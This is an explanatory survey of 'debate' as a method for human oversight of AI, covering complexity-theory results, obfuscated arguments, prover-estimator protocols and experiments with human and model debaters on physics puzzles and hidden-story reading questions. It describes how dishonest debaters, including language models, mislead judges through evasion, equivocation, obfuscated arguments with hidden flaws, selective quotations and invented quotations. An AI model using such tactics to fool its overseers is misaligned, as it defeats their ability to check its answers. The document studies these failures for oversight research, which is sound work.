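To see how much debate could add to a judge's abilities, Irving and colleagues replaced the person with an algorithm, H, that runs in polynomial time. This means that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. They gave the debaters unlimited computing power. The questions that H can then settle depend on the number of statements it sees:

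| What H sees | When the answer is yes | Class of questions |
|---|---|---|
| The question q | H(q) | P |
| q and a proposed solution | ∃x H(q, x) | NP |
| q, a solution and a rebuttal | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) | Σ₂P |
| q and n alternating statements | ∃x₁ ∀x₂ … H(q, x₁, …, xₙ) | ΣₙP, the nth level of the polynomial hierarchy |
| q and polynomially many statements | The same, with n growing with the length of q | PSPACE |

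The symbol ∃ means "there is some statement" and ∀ means "for every statement". In the third row, the first debater wins if they can make a statement x to which no reply y is good enough. PSPACE contains every question that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

Suppose, for example, that Alice claims there are seven primes from 1 to 16, when there are six. She has to say how many are in each half, and her numbers must add up to seven. She correctly gives four for 1 to 8, so she has to give three for 9 to 16, where there are only two. Bob picks that half. Alice then gives one for 9 to 12 and two for 13 to 16, and Bob picks the second range, which contains only the prime 13. Two more splits leave her claiming that 15 is prime. The judge only has to check a few sums and test that one number. A range of 2¹⁰⁰ numbers would take only 100 splits.

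Under the general theorem, every problem in PSPACE has a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play gives the right answer. The judge's designer can tailor it to the problem, and it never makes a mistake. The debaters always find the best move, even if that takes exponential computation. In the example, Bob has to know which of Alice's counts is false. Irving and colleagues presented the result as an analogy and didn't expect real models to solve all of PSPACE. They also doubted whether people could follow a debate of 100 statements, or judge steps involving concepts they don't understand.

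With ideal players, the judge has to read very little. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) let one debater write out the result of every step in a computation and the other point to a mistake. The judge checks only that step. For a circuit with a million logic gates, the judge reads about 23 bits (log₂(1,000,000) + 3).

### Digits seen through a few pixels

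Irving and colleagues ran one small experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge was a neural network trained to recognise a digit from four or six randomly chosen non-blank pixels. Two debaters saw the whole image. One argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns revealing a pixel to the judge. The debaters were search programs that planned their moves by testing how the judge would respond.

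| Pixels shown | Judge's accuracy with random pixels (%) | With debate, liar not committed to one digit (%) | With debate, liar committed to one digit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2 | 59.7 | 85.2 |
| 6 | 59.4 | 74.4 | 88.9 |

The headline results, in the last column, exaggerate the effect of debate because the judge only had to compare the two digits that the debaters had claimed, whereas with random pixels it chose among ten. On the other hand, the honest debater had to beat the most successful of the nine possible lies. In the middle column, the judge chose among all ten digits, and any wrong choice counted as a win for the liar. Debate raised accuracy by 11.5 and 15 points under those rules. The large difference between the last two columns suggests that making the liar commit to a digit matters a great deal.

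The experiment shows that an honest side can win by choosing evidence well, even against an opponent who also chooses well. It is not evidence about people, because the judge had no prior beliefs and read no language, so no one could flatter or confuse it. The debaters could choose misleading pixels but could not lie about a pixel's position or brightness, whereas most deception in an ordinary argument relies on false statements.

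Irving and colleagues also built a website where people argued over whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog. Each debater could reveal one pixel. In informal games, lying was extremely difficult for players who knew the rules, but the researchers didn't test this formally.

### Physics questions with human debaters

In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI tried debate with people in every role. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes these trials, which used puzzles from the book *Thinking Physics* that require a good grasp of concepts but little calculation. One puzzle is about what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts (it stays the same). An honest debater defended the right answer, and the other debater defended a wrong one. The team wanted judges to be right more than 90 percent of the time after spending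 at most ten minutes on a debate.

Debates in free text fell short of this, even when intelligent, motivated judges spent about an hour and could talk to the debaters. The team then gave up its plan to compare large numbers of judgements with baselines. Instead, its members debated among themselves, looked for ways to cheat, and changed the rules to prevent cheating. The trials therefore produced a list of failures but little evidence of how often ordinary judges would be fooled.

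Dishonest debaters often avoided the weak part of their case. In one debate, the honest side asked whether the water level would still be the same if the ice had frozen unevenly. The other side pretended not to understand and asked its own question. Dishonest debaters also tried to control how the judge approached the problem by breaking it down in a misleading way, then making claims that were each true but together led to the wrong answer. Honest debaters who only attacked this account tended to do worse than those who also presented their own.

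Under the new rules, both debaters presented their arguments at the same time, as a few short claims. Each then objected to the other's claims, and the next round dealt with one disputed objection. The judge decided the whole debate based on its final round. These rules made evasion harder but ambiguity more useful, because the judge now saw only a fragment of the argument, at most a few hundred characters long.

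One dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, it does displace more water, but the total displacement need not rise, so the water need not spill over. If it means the ice and the air together, the displacement doesn't increase. The debater used whichever meaning helped defend the part of the argument being challenged.

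The team's remedy was cross-examination, in which a debater can question a copy of the opponent saved when it made the statement. The copy has no information about which part of the argument will be attacked, so it can't choose the convenient meaning. The honest debater attacks the conclusion that the water spills over if the copy answers "only the ice", or the claim about displacement if it answers "the ice and the air". If several copies give different answers, the honest debater can show the judge the contradiction.

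Developers can easily copy a model but not a person, so human debaters had to approximate copying, for example by going back to an earlier statement and replaying the debate from there. Barnes and colleagues found cross-examination promising in several cases. In theory, it expands the class of questions that debate can resolve from PSPACE to NEXP, the class whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time.

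### A flaw that neither side can find

Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, then reported a problem that these rules didn't solve. A dishonest debater can make an obfuscated argument, which is a long argument with a fatal flaw that neither debater can find, even though the honest debater knows the conclusion is false.

The recipe is simple. Let F be the false conclusion. The dishonest debater chooses a related statement A that neither side can settle and that is about as likely to be true as false. The argument then has two steps:

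- A is true.
- If A is true, then F is true.

Exactly one of these steps is false, but neither debater knows which. The dishonest debater can split each step the same way, using a new unsettled statement each time. Every round doubles the number of steps but still leaves only one false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 steps, and an honest debater who challenges one at random has about a 0.1 percent chance of choosing the false one.

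An honest argument can look the same to the judge as an obfuscated one. It may also have a thousand steps that all have to hold, and a dishonest opponent can insist that one must be wrong without saying which. A judge who accepts any argument in which the opponent can't show a flaw will accept obfuscated arguments, but one who rejects long arguments whenever the opponent claims a hidden flaw will reject honest ones.

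Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with a very large number, the product of two primes. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime but doesn't reveal its factors. A liar can claim that it has no factor below some value X and none above it, and an honest debater who can't find the factors doesn't know which claim to attack. A judge might learn to distrust such an obviously odd argument. The researchers were more concerned that they seemed able to build subtler arguments of the same kind for every physics question they had studied, though they hadn't systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws.

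The honest arguments were also hard to judge. In two of them, the researchers had written out about 30 steps before they were halfway through, and the judge often had to be at least 99 percent sure of a single step to side with the honest debater.

Obfuscated arguments undermine the reason for reading only one path. The path is informative if the honest debater can steer it towards the flaw, but the PSPACE theorem guarantees this only for debaters with unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano concluded that with realistic debaters, judges can trust an argument only if it is short enough to check in full or robust enough that it would take many flaws to make it wrong. Random checks would find a flaw in either kind.

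This excludes much of what experts know. An experienced physicist may see at once that an approach is going wrong because it feels unlike approaches that have worked before. The physicist may be right to be confident but have no argument a layperson could follow step by step. A model that had learned from many examples could be in the same position.

### Writing out the whole argument

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) developed a protocol in which one model writes out every step of its argument, so that it can't hide a flaw, and the other points to a step it disputes. The judge checks only that step. The honest model needs only a polynomial amount of computation, even against a dishonest model with unlimited computing power, and the number of human judgements doesn't grow with the length of the argument.

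The main assumption is that a complete written argument exists, which people could check themselves given enough time. For example, a model drafting a long contract could justify every clause this way, and a person would check only one disputed point. The protocol saves the judge's time, but it doesn't help with conclusions for which nobody can write such an argument.

Human judgements also vary. Suppose a model reviews research on whether caffeine helps students learn and excludes a study because it estimates a 75 percent chance that a person would find a clear flaw in it. If the other model objects, several people read the study. The first model wins if close to 75 percent of them find the flaw.

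For such cases, the proof also requires that small changes in the judgements have only a limited effect on the conclusion. If the probability of each judgement changes by at most ε, the probability of the final answer must change by no more than Kε. The number of judgements needed grows with K² but not with the length of the argument. It can still be large, since with K = 1 the formula in the published protocol gives tens of millions of judgements of the disputed step. A practical version would need either weaker guarantees or a method that needs fewer judgements.

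### Estimating where the flaw might be

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, tried to keep the short path without requiring the honest side to find the flaw. One model, the prover, answers the question and splits its argument into subclaims. The other, the estimator, estimates the probability that each subclaim is true. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low. The two models repeat this on smaller and smaller claims until a person can judge one directly. The prover earns a reward for correctly predicting the direction of the estimator's errors, with more for larger errors.

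Suppose a dishonest prover splits a false claim into ten subclaims, nine true and one false, and neither it nor the estimator knows which is false. The estimator gives each subclaim a 90 percent chance of being true. The burden of finding the flaw then shifts to the prover, which must pick the false subclaim to earn much. It will probably pick a true one, where the estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If it obfuscates again in the next round, the error shrinks to about one point.

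But the estimator can also defeat a true claim by casting a little doubt on many subclaims. The protocol therefore needs honest arguments to be stable. If each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion must change with probability at most ρε, where ρ is a fairly small number. The paper gives the example of a drug that two thirds of studies support. To overturn the majority, a quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong, so ρ is 4. In a proof with 100 steps that must all hold, a single error overturns the conclusion, so ρ is 100.

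Stability is the main assumption, but the prover must also be able to answer all the subclaims in its argument. If the prover has no stable argument for a true answer, the protocol rejects that answer, which is unhelpful but safer than approving a false claim.

The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions, so the judge may still be wrong about a particular one. The estimator's computation can grow exponentially with the number of subclaims in each round, so that number has to stay small. The proof shows only that a good estimator exists, and it constructs one using the true answers. Researchers have since begun to test whether ordinary training would produce one. Three additional authors found and corrected an error in the original proof's definition of stability. The argument in the UK AI Security Institute's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* is conditional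 on a solution to obfuscated arguments.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) replaced the average guarantee with one for each question, using a simpler protocol for the same kind of stable argument. Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 papers support a claim, when most don't. At most 49 do, so she has misreported at least 17 of the 66, and Bob has about a one in four chance of catching her by checking one at random. If she says that 50 of 99 support it, a single false report could change the result, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. The rules let him object instead that her argument is too sensitive, and she then loses.

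The chance of catching a lie shrinks with each added level of argument. With ρ = 4 and five levels, it can be as low as 1 in 1,024 per debate, so training might need thousands of debates to catch a lie reliably. Li and colleagues proved that no protocol can do fundamentally better on such arguments if it uses people's answers to questions but assumes nothing about how they reach them.

Judges may be able to check some arguments without an opposing debater. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, point out that debate needs two equally capable models with the right incentives, one of which tells the truth. They show that a judge can instead question a single untrusted model, provided that a small share of wrong answers from people would not change the result. However, their method needs a precise description of the whole computation in advance, while debaters can build their arguments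 as they go.

All these protocols still depend on people judging the last small question well enough. In the 2023 paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues allowed for random variation in human judgement, but left open what happens when people are consistently wrong about certain questions. A debater who knew which questions those were could steer the debate towards them.

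## Debates about a text the judge cannot read

One of the simplest questions a debate can leave to a judge is whether a passage supports a debater's claim about it. Between 2022 and 2024, researchers tested debate on such questions, using stories from QuALITY. Arguments didn't help the judges in the first two experiments, but debate helped them a great deal in the next two. This is partly because the later judges couldn't read the story, and partly because the researchers changed what they compared debate with.

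### Arguments that added nothing to quotations

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), 14 professional writers read whole stories and argued for assigned answers, about half of which were wrong. Each argument had at most 500 characters and came with one to three short quotations from the story. When a judge chose a writer's answer, the writer earned a bonus of 10 cents if it was correct and 50 cents if it was wrong, because wrong answers are harder to defend.

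One question was about what showed that Si, a retiring space pilot, was humble. The right answer was that he didn't expect people at a fashionable bar to treat him as a celebrity, and the wrong answer was his behaviour at a banquet where he received a gold watch. The writer defending the wrong answer quoted a real passage in which Si would have preferred a more tangible reward, and presented it as a sign that he didn't care about prestige.

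The judges were 194 online workers who could open the story but had only 90 seconds to study the material. On about half of the questions, they chose the right answer from two options 68.0 percent of the time with the story alone, 73.3 percent when they also had the quotations, and 71.7 percent when they had the arguments as well. The three conditions ranked in the same order on the remaining questions, for which the researchers had picked the wrong answer in slightly different ways. The quotations therefore improved the judges' accuracy, but adding the arguments did not improve it further.

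The time limit probably doesn't explain the result. Judges who had the arguments typically answered after 57 seconds, and in a pilot study, giving judges 60, 90 or 120 seconds made almost no difference. Distrust of the arguments doesn't explain it either. Of 91 judges who answered a survey, 21 said they had ignored the arguments, some only after finding them too misleading. But judges who read the arguments were no more accurate than those who ignored them.

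Parrish and colleagues suspected that the arguments failed because neither writer had answered the other. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), they had new writers rebut each of the existing arguments. They also used 16 judges, the better-performing half of a trial group, and gave them up to five minutes for each judgement. Judges could abstain, and under the first pay scheme they could expect to earn more by doing so when they were less than 60 percent confident. The second scheme raised that threshold to 75 percent.

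| Judges' final decisions | Right (%) | Wrong (%) | Abstained (%) | Right, when they answered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First scheme, quotations only | 74.8 | 17.5 | 7.7 | 81.0 |
| First scheme, with arguments | 72.2 | 20.7 | 7.1 | 77.7 |
| Second scheme, quotations only | 66.7 | 13.7 | 19.6 | 83.0 |
| Second scheme, with arguments | 64.7 | 13.3 | 22.0 | 82.9 |

The counter-arguments made little difference to accuracy. Under the first scheme, judges with arguments were right 72.8 percent of the time before reading the counter-arguments and 72.2 percent afterwards. None of the differences in accuracy between judges with and without arguments was statistically significant.

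Poor writing is an unlikely cause. The researchers rated a sample of the arguments, and the average for every type was above 7 out of 10. At least 85 percent of the counter-arguments clearly responded to the argument they were meant to attack. The researchers also noticed that some questions, such as those about a story's mood, were open to interpretation. Both sides could be fairly convincing on these questions, and a rebuttal had no plain error to expose.

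### Hiding the story

Michael and colleagues suggested three reasons for these null results. The debates ended after one rebuttal, so writers never had to defend themselves against further criticism. The judges couldn't ask questions, and they could learn so much by skimming the story that they may have paid little attention to the arguments. Michael and colleagues changed all three conditions in their own experiment.

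Nineteen people served as both debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates from New York University's debate team, six belonged to the research team, and one was a master's student who had studied Jewish legal argument for six years. The judge never saw the story. The two debaters wrote their opening statements at the same time, then took turns with the judge until the judge ended the debate. A debater could write up to 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotations. The software highlighted genuine quotations, so the judge knew that those words were in the story. A consultant had twice as much space, so the judge received the same amount of text per round in both conditions.

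Judges tried to maximize their average score, log₂(p) − 0.05t, where p is their final probability for the right answer and t is the number of extra rounds. The 0.05 penalty per extra round discourages judges from prolonging the debate until they have seen most of the story.

A well-calibrated judge who is p sure of an answer and stops can expect a score of −H(p), before the charge for rounds, where

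H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

H measures the judge's uncertainty in bits, so another round is worthwhile if the judge expects it to reduce H by more than 0.05 on average. At 90 percent confidence, H is 0.47. Suppose the judge thinks another round has a four in five chance of raising their confidence to 95 percent and would otherwise lower it to 70 percent. H would then average 0.41, a reduction of 0.06, so the round is just worth having. If the chance of reaching 95 percent were instead two in three, and confidence would otherwise fall to 80 percent, the average reduction would be only 0.04, and the judge should stop.

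An undecided judge should continue if they expect another round to shift their confidence by at least about 13 percentage points in either direction. Above roughly 99.4 percent confidence, a judge would lose more than they gained from another round, even if it revealed the answer for certain.

The team ran debates and consultancies with people as the experts, and then with GPT-4:

| Experts | Sessions | Judge accuracy (%) | Average rounds | Information gained per round (bits) | Average score |
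|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 154 | 84 | 2.7 | 0.09 | −0.89 |
| People, consultancy | 96 | 74 | 4.0 | 0.01 | −1.24 |
| GPT-4, debate | 87 | 78 | 3.8 | 0.00 | −1.20 |
| GPT-4, consultancy | 76 | 80 | 4.2 | 0.01 | −1.16 |

Each round lowered the judge's score by 0.05 bits, and only debates between people gave judges more information per round than that. In the other three conditions, judges would have scored better by answering 50 percent at the start and stopping.

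Judges who were right three quarters of the time learned almost nothing by this measure because a confident mistake lowers the score more than a confident correct answer raises it. A judge who moves from 50 to 90 percent confidence gains 0.85 bits if they are right and loses 2.32 if they are wrong, so they have to be right 73 percent of the time to break even. Debate between people improved calibration as well as accuracy, with an expected calibration error of 0.11, compared with 0.16 or 0.17 in the other conditions. Judges were still overconfident after these debates. When they were at least 95 percent sure, they were right 88 percent of the time.

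### How firm the ten-point difference is

With human experts, the difference between debate and consultancy was only just significant (p = 0.04). Given the sample sizes, the 95 percent intervals are about 84 ± 6 percent for debate and 74 ± 9 percent for consultancy. The interval for the difference runs from about zero to 21 points.

The comparison also wasn't fully controlled. Michael and colleagues began collecting debates in February 2023 but introduced consultancy only in June and GPT-4 in July, and some participants came and went in between. Before they first judged a consultancy, many judges had practised on debates, received the right answer after each one and discussed their mistakes in group sessions. This practice may have made them better judges in general or prepared them for debate in particular. The difference between debate and consultancy was still significant (p = 0.0487)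 in a statistical model that allowed for differences in skill between judges, but the model didn't allow for differences in skill between debaters or between consultants.

The researchers read every session with human experts that ended in a wrong decision, about 25 from each condition, and recorded one or more causes for each mistake. In 52 percent of the mistaken consultancies, the judge had failed to get the decisive evidence out of a dishonest consultant. The equivalent failure in debate, an honest debater neglecting important evidence, occurred in 46 percent of the mistaken debates. Judges overlooked a clear argument from the honest side in 38 percent. In 25 percent they stopped after a single round, before either side could answer the other, and in 8 percent they stopped immediately after changing their minds.

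Michael and colleagues find this encouraging, because greater skill would help honest debaters use the evidence and dishonest consultants hide it. But it would also help dishonest debaters. They acknowledge that dishonest debaters' missed opportunities are hard to identify, because a reader has to invent a better lie and guess whether the judge would have believed it. The list of errors may therefore make debate look safer than it is.

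With GPT-4 as the expert, debate and consultancy gave similar results, but the samples were too small to rule out an advantage for debate of about 10 points, the size of the effect with human experts. GPT-4 was also bad at both debating and consulting. It quoted the story less than half as much as people did, and in debates 35 percent of what it quoted was repetition, compared with 3 percent for human debaters.

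GPT-4 was also bad at arguing for wrong answers. Judges were right 87 percent of the time when the GPT-4 consultant defended a wrong answer and 74 percent of the time when it defended the right one, perhaps because its false arguments were clumsy enough to recognize. Human consultants defending a wrong answer fooled the judge 40 percent of the time. Consultancy with GPT-4 was therefore an easier test than the worst case it was meant to represent.

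### Model debaters and verified quotations

Within a few months, model debaters did much better. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4-Turbo for the main tests. Debates and consultancies lasted three rounds, and they limited the experts' text to 900 words in total because model judges tend to favour longer arguments.

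A program looked for an exact match for each quotation in the story, ignoring punctuation and capitalization, and marked the quotation as verified or unverified. The judge was told to trust only verified quotations. Without this check, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a different story, and a judge who couldn't read the original would have no way to tell. The program confirms only that the words appear in the story, so it would have verified the passage about Si's gold watch, which the writer used to support a wrong answer.

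A small amount of checking may even do harm. *Limited verification can hurt debate oversight*, an online post about a similar experiment, varied how many facts the judge could check. A judge model with 70 billion parameters sided with the dishonest debater in 1.9 percent of debates when it could check nothing, and in 9.4 percent when it could check two facts. It never did so with 20 checks, but that result comes from only 39 debates. A few checks may do harm because a judge that confirms one true statement becomes too willing to believe the same debater's other statements.

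Khan and colleagues report the following accuracies. The model judge was GPT-4-Turbo, the same model as the debaters.

| What the judge had | Model judge (%) | Human judges (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The question and two answers | 48 | 60 |
| Consultancy | 54 | 78 |
| Debate | 76 | 88 |
| The full story | 92.5 | At least 89 (estimate) |

The first row shows that the model judge didn't remember the stories from its training data, which it could have done because the texts are public. Debate recovered about 60 percent of the gap between this baseline and the model judge's score with the full story. For human judges, debate recovered nearly all of the gap if people who have read the story would score 89 percent, and 70 percent of it if they would score 100.

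Khan and colleagues recruited 30 human judges and kept 21 after a training phase, selecting them for their explanations and their agreement with one another rather than their accuracy. In the final test, judges did better with debate than with consultancy, both when they only read a transcript (p = 0.001) and when they could also question the experts (p = 0.048). The test produced 953 judgements on only 47 questions, so they are less informative than 953 independent judgements would be. However, in several earlier trials on other questions, human judges who read debates between GPT-4 models scored between 86 and 92 percent, always higher than with consultancy.

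In the first of those trials, the debaters were GPT-4 models much like the one Michael and colleagues had used, and the researchers did not select their best arguments. Selection therefore can't be the only reason debate between models worked this time. Better prompts and the fixed number of rounds may have contributed. Michael and colleagues had warned that they might not have worked hard enough on GPT-4's prompt.

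### Selecting the most persuasive argument

Khan and colleagues also tested the effect of making debaters more persuasive. They did this without retraining the debaters, mostly by best-of-*n* sampling. The strongest debaters generated 16 versions of each argument. A second model, which had no access to the story, received each version with a placeholder reply from the opponent and estimated the probability that the debater's answer was right. The debater used the version with the highest estimate.

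In one example, a debater had to argue that the narrator of a story did not regard a con man named Gorb as a hero. Two versions of the argument quoted the narrator's suspicions. The selecting model gave the answer a probability of 99.98 percent after reading the first version and 95.4 percent after reading the second, so it selected the first. This procedure needs no answer key, because it measures only how convincing an argument is.

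In another method, a critic that could read the story wrote several comments on a draft, a selecting model picked the most helpful one, and the debater revised the draft. This made debaters more persuasive than they were without help, but less persuasive than best-of-16 did.

To compare debaters, the researchers held a tournament among 20 of them, made from four language models with different amounts of selection, and calculated Elo ratings as chess organisations do. The ratings predict how often one debater beats another when each argues both sides of every question:

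P(debater 1 wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400))

A debater rated 100 points above its opponent should win 64 percent of the time. Claude 2.1 without selection was rated 0 by definition. GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16 was rated 141 across all model judges, so it should beat Claude 2.1 without selection about 69 percent of the time.

The researchers then had each debater argue against a copy of itself. The judge chose the right answer more often when the debaters had higher ratings. This held for three model judges, including two that had not been used to select the arguments. In consultancy, however, judges became less accurate as consultants became more persuasive.

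### Why the two trends differ

Each debater also had separate ratings for its performance with right answers and with wrong ones. When a debater faces its own copy, the judge's accuracy depends only on the difference between the two:

accuracy = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(E_right − E_wrong)/400))

Selection raises accuracy only if it adds more points to the rating of the side with the right answer than to the other side's. A 100-point lead for the side with the right answer corresponds to 64 percent accuracy, and a 200-point lead to 76 percent, which is close to what the best debaters achieved. In the tournament, this lead grew as debaters became more persuasive.

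A likely reason is that the stories usually contain more genuine evidence for the right answer, so a debater who gets better at finding convincing passages has more to find when arguing for it. Within each model family, stronger debaters used more verified quotations. Weaker debaters more often invented quotations or repeated old ones.

In consultancy, selection helped the dishonest side more. Khan and colleagues suggest that RLHF had already made the models good at defending true answers and bad at defending false ones, so they had more room to improve at the latter. Suppose selection raises an honest consultant's success rate from 85 to 90 percent and a dishonest consultant's from 35 to 55 percent. The judge's accuracy then falls from 75 to 67.5 percent, although both consultants have become more convincing.

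The same models could have improved at deception in debate as much as in consultancy, yet accuracy in debate rose. This suggests that the opponent made the difference by showing the judge passages that a dishonest consultant would leave out. The error analysis supports this. In 74 percent of the consultancies that people decided wrongly, they had failed to extract the key evidence from a consultant defending the wrong answer.

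Choosing the best of 16 arguments, though, pushes debaters toward winning less strongly than training a model over thousands of debates would. The debaters' honesty training may also have made debate look more effective than it is. When a debater admits its answer is wrong, the judge learns which answer is right, and Khan and colleagues repeatedly revised their prompts to make such admissions rarer. They caution that debate might not work with models that are inclined to deceive.

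Human judges were also less accurate when weaker models debated, which fits the trend. But their results with the two weaker debaters were very similar, even though model judges had rated those debaters 139 points apart. Evidently, somewhat different things persuade models and people, so a developer who selected arguments for their effect on a model couldn't assume they would affect people the same way.

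### Better evidence or better judgement

The main objection to all these gains is that the debaters may only be finding relevant passages for the judge. That could make the judge more accurate without making them any better at telling a good argument from a bad one.

Much of the evidence fits this objection. In Khan and colleagues' experiments, the judge was most accurate when it saw only the model debaters' quotations, less accurate when it also saw their arguments, and least accurate when it saw only arguments. In their survey, 81 percent of the human judges said they relied mostly on quotations. When people judged a debate wrongly, the most common cause was the honest debater's poor choice of quotations, which was present in 67 percent of cases.

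In the early experiments too, quotations raised accuracy by about five points when the story was available for 90 seconds, and arguments added nothing. Parrish and colleagues used quotations without arguments as their baseline, so they could detect only what the arguments added. The later studies compared debate with consultancy or with no help, and their results include the benefit of the quotations. The experiments therefore contradict one another much less than their headline results suggest.

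Later results also help assess the three reasons Michael and colleagues gave for the early failures. Letting human judges ask questions made no difference to their accuracy in debates between models. Longer debates didn't help either. Model judges did best after one or two rounds, and *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) found no difference between one-turn and two-turn debates, even with trained debaters. That leaves the hidden story as the most plausible of the three reasons, at least for debates between models. People may still need more than one round, since a quarter of the wrong judgments in debates between people came from judges who stopped after the first.

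Debate helps judges who cannot read the story, but less than reading it would. The model judge scored 76 percent with a debate and 92.5 percent with the full text. In their 2024 experiments, Kenton and colleagues found that judges given a debate were more accurate than judges given neither a debate nor the text, but no more accurate than judges given the text.

Khan and colleagues also ran early trials on questions with no hidden text. When GPT-4 served as both debaters and judge, debate did worse on nine of 10 question sets than the best method in which GPT-4 answered alone. Debates between GPT-4 models also didn't help Claude 2, a somewhat weaker judge. These trials used older models and simple set-ups, so they don't show that debate can't work on such questions. But the results are what one would expect if most of debate's benefit came from information that the judge lacked.

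Judges can lack information even when no text is hidden from them, as in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). In that study, people's accuracy on claims about little-known technologies rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent after they read a debate. The debaters probably knew many facts that the judges didn't.

Debate is more than ordinary search, because the amount of text judges saw can't explain its advantage. In the experiments with human experts, consultants quoted about 402 characters of new text per round, compared with 362 from the two debaters together. By the end, consultants had revealed 5.8 percent of the story and debaters 3.5 percent, yet judges were less accurate with consultants.

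Debate adds a second expert with a motive to find whatever the first one left out. If a lone consultant offers no evidence against an answer, there may be none, or the consultant may be hiding it. The judge has better reason to think none exists when a capable opponent has searched and found none.

This kind of debate would be useful to someone supervising a model that has read thousands of pages of contracts or medical records, if a program can verify the quotations and a few short passages settle the question. It would be less useful when the evidence is spread across many small details, as in the love story that runs over 30 chapters. Khan and colleagues found that in 26 percent of the debates the judge got wrong, the answer was hard to demonstrate with quotations.

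None of these experiments compared judges who had the story and a debate about it with judges who had only the story, when both groups had unlimited time. If debate improves judgement itself, the judges who also had the debate should do better, especially on questions that people get wrong even after reading the whole text.

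## Debates about a problem the judge can see

When the judge can see the whole problem, debaters can help only by pointing out something in the problem or the answer that the judge has missed. In most of these experiments, judges are more accurate after a debate than after hearing a single expert argue for one answer, but they are often no more accurate than judges who get no help.

### Nine sets of questions

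In 2024, Kenton and colleagues ran the broadest test. They took 128 questions from each of nine sets and cut every question to two answer options. In three sets, only the experts could read the source text. In five others, the judge saw everything the experts saw. These five sets covered general exam questions, graduate-level science, school maths, logic puzzles and questions written to tempt people into false answers. The ninth set had images, which the judge could also see.

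Gemini 1.5 Pro played the experts in three-round debates and consultancies. The judges were Gemini 1.5 Pro itself and three weaker models. Debate beat ordinary consultancy on all the tasks, but the comparison with direct answering was less favourable. With a hidden text, debate helped every judge except Gemma 7B, the weakest. On the five text-only sets with nothing hidden, the result depended on the judge:

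| Judge | Debate compared with direct answering |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Worse |

Kenton and colleagues think that Gemma 7B was too weak to learn much from a debate. Gemini 1.5 Pro was as strong as the debaters, so its result is little evidence about supervising a stronger system. That leaves two informative judges, and debate significantly helped one of them (p = 0.037). This is weak evidence, since the researchers tested several judges and kinds of task. On the image questions, where only Gemini 1.5 Pro could serve as judge, debate and direct answering did not differ significantly.

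*Debating for Better Reasoning* (2025) also used image questions but hid the images from the judge, which makes it closer to the hidden-text experiments. It warns that an eloquent debater can mislead such a judge by describing things that aren't in the image. A judge who can see the image could catch these false descriptions, but also needs the debaters less.

Judges did about as well after one round of debate as after three, and selecting the most persuasive of four arguments didn't noticeably change their accuracy. Asking judges to reason before deciding either made no difference or made them less accurate, perhaps because they then paid less attention to the experts' better reasoning.

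Stronger debaters also had a smaller effect than Khan and colleagues had found with QuALITY. They made the judge more accurate when the text was hidden, but the trend was much less clear when nothing was hidden. The debater with the right answer had an advantage at every level of skill, but that advantage didn't reliably grow as the debaters got stronger. The evidence that debate will improve as models do therefore comes mainly from experiments with a hidden text.

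These results may understate what debate can do. Developers usually train and test models on answering questions, so the judges probably had much more practice at that than at weighing opposing arguments. Weak models may also be poor substitutes for people. In experiments by Carro and colleagues, debate corrected people's mistaken judgements but not those of weaker AI models.

### A consultant who has to lie half the time

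Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary consultancy is probably an easy baseline to beat, because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. Suppose a judge accepts 80 percent of right answers and 60 percent of wrong ones after hearing a consultant. In ordinary consultancy, the judge is correct 80 percent of the time when the consultant argues for the right answer and 40 percent when it argues for the wrong one, or 60 percent overall. If the consultant instead chooses its own answer and is right 84 percent of the time, the judge scores about 74 percent with the same acceptance rates. A debate in which the judge scored 70 percent would therefore beat ordinary consultancy but lose to consultancy where the consultant chooses its answer.

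In *Open consultancy*, Roger (2024) argued that researchers should use consultancy in which the expert chooses its side as their baseline. Suppose developers train such an expert by rewarding it for convincing the judge. If its best arguments for the right answer are more convincing than its best arguments for the wrong one, and the expert can tell, it earns the most reward by arguing for the right answer, even if it would rather deceive the judge. After training, the developers can then use its choice as the answer. Ordinary consultancy, which assigns the side at random, also does better than chance only if the arguments for the right answer are more convincing, so Roger sees little benefit in the random assignment.

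Open consultancy could even beat debate when the judge is erratic. In one of Roger's examples, the judge reads only Spanish, and only a few of the available quotations are in Spanish. A Spanish quotation that supports the right answer convinces the judge completely, while any other quotation leaves the judge at 50 percent. The expert doesn't know which quotations the judge can read, so in a debate the judge usually has to guess. A trained open consultant always argues for the right answer, because only that side can convince the judge.

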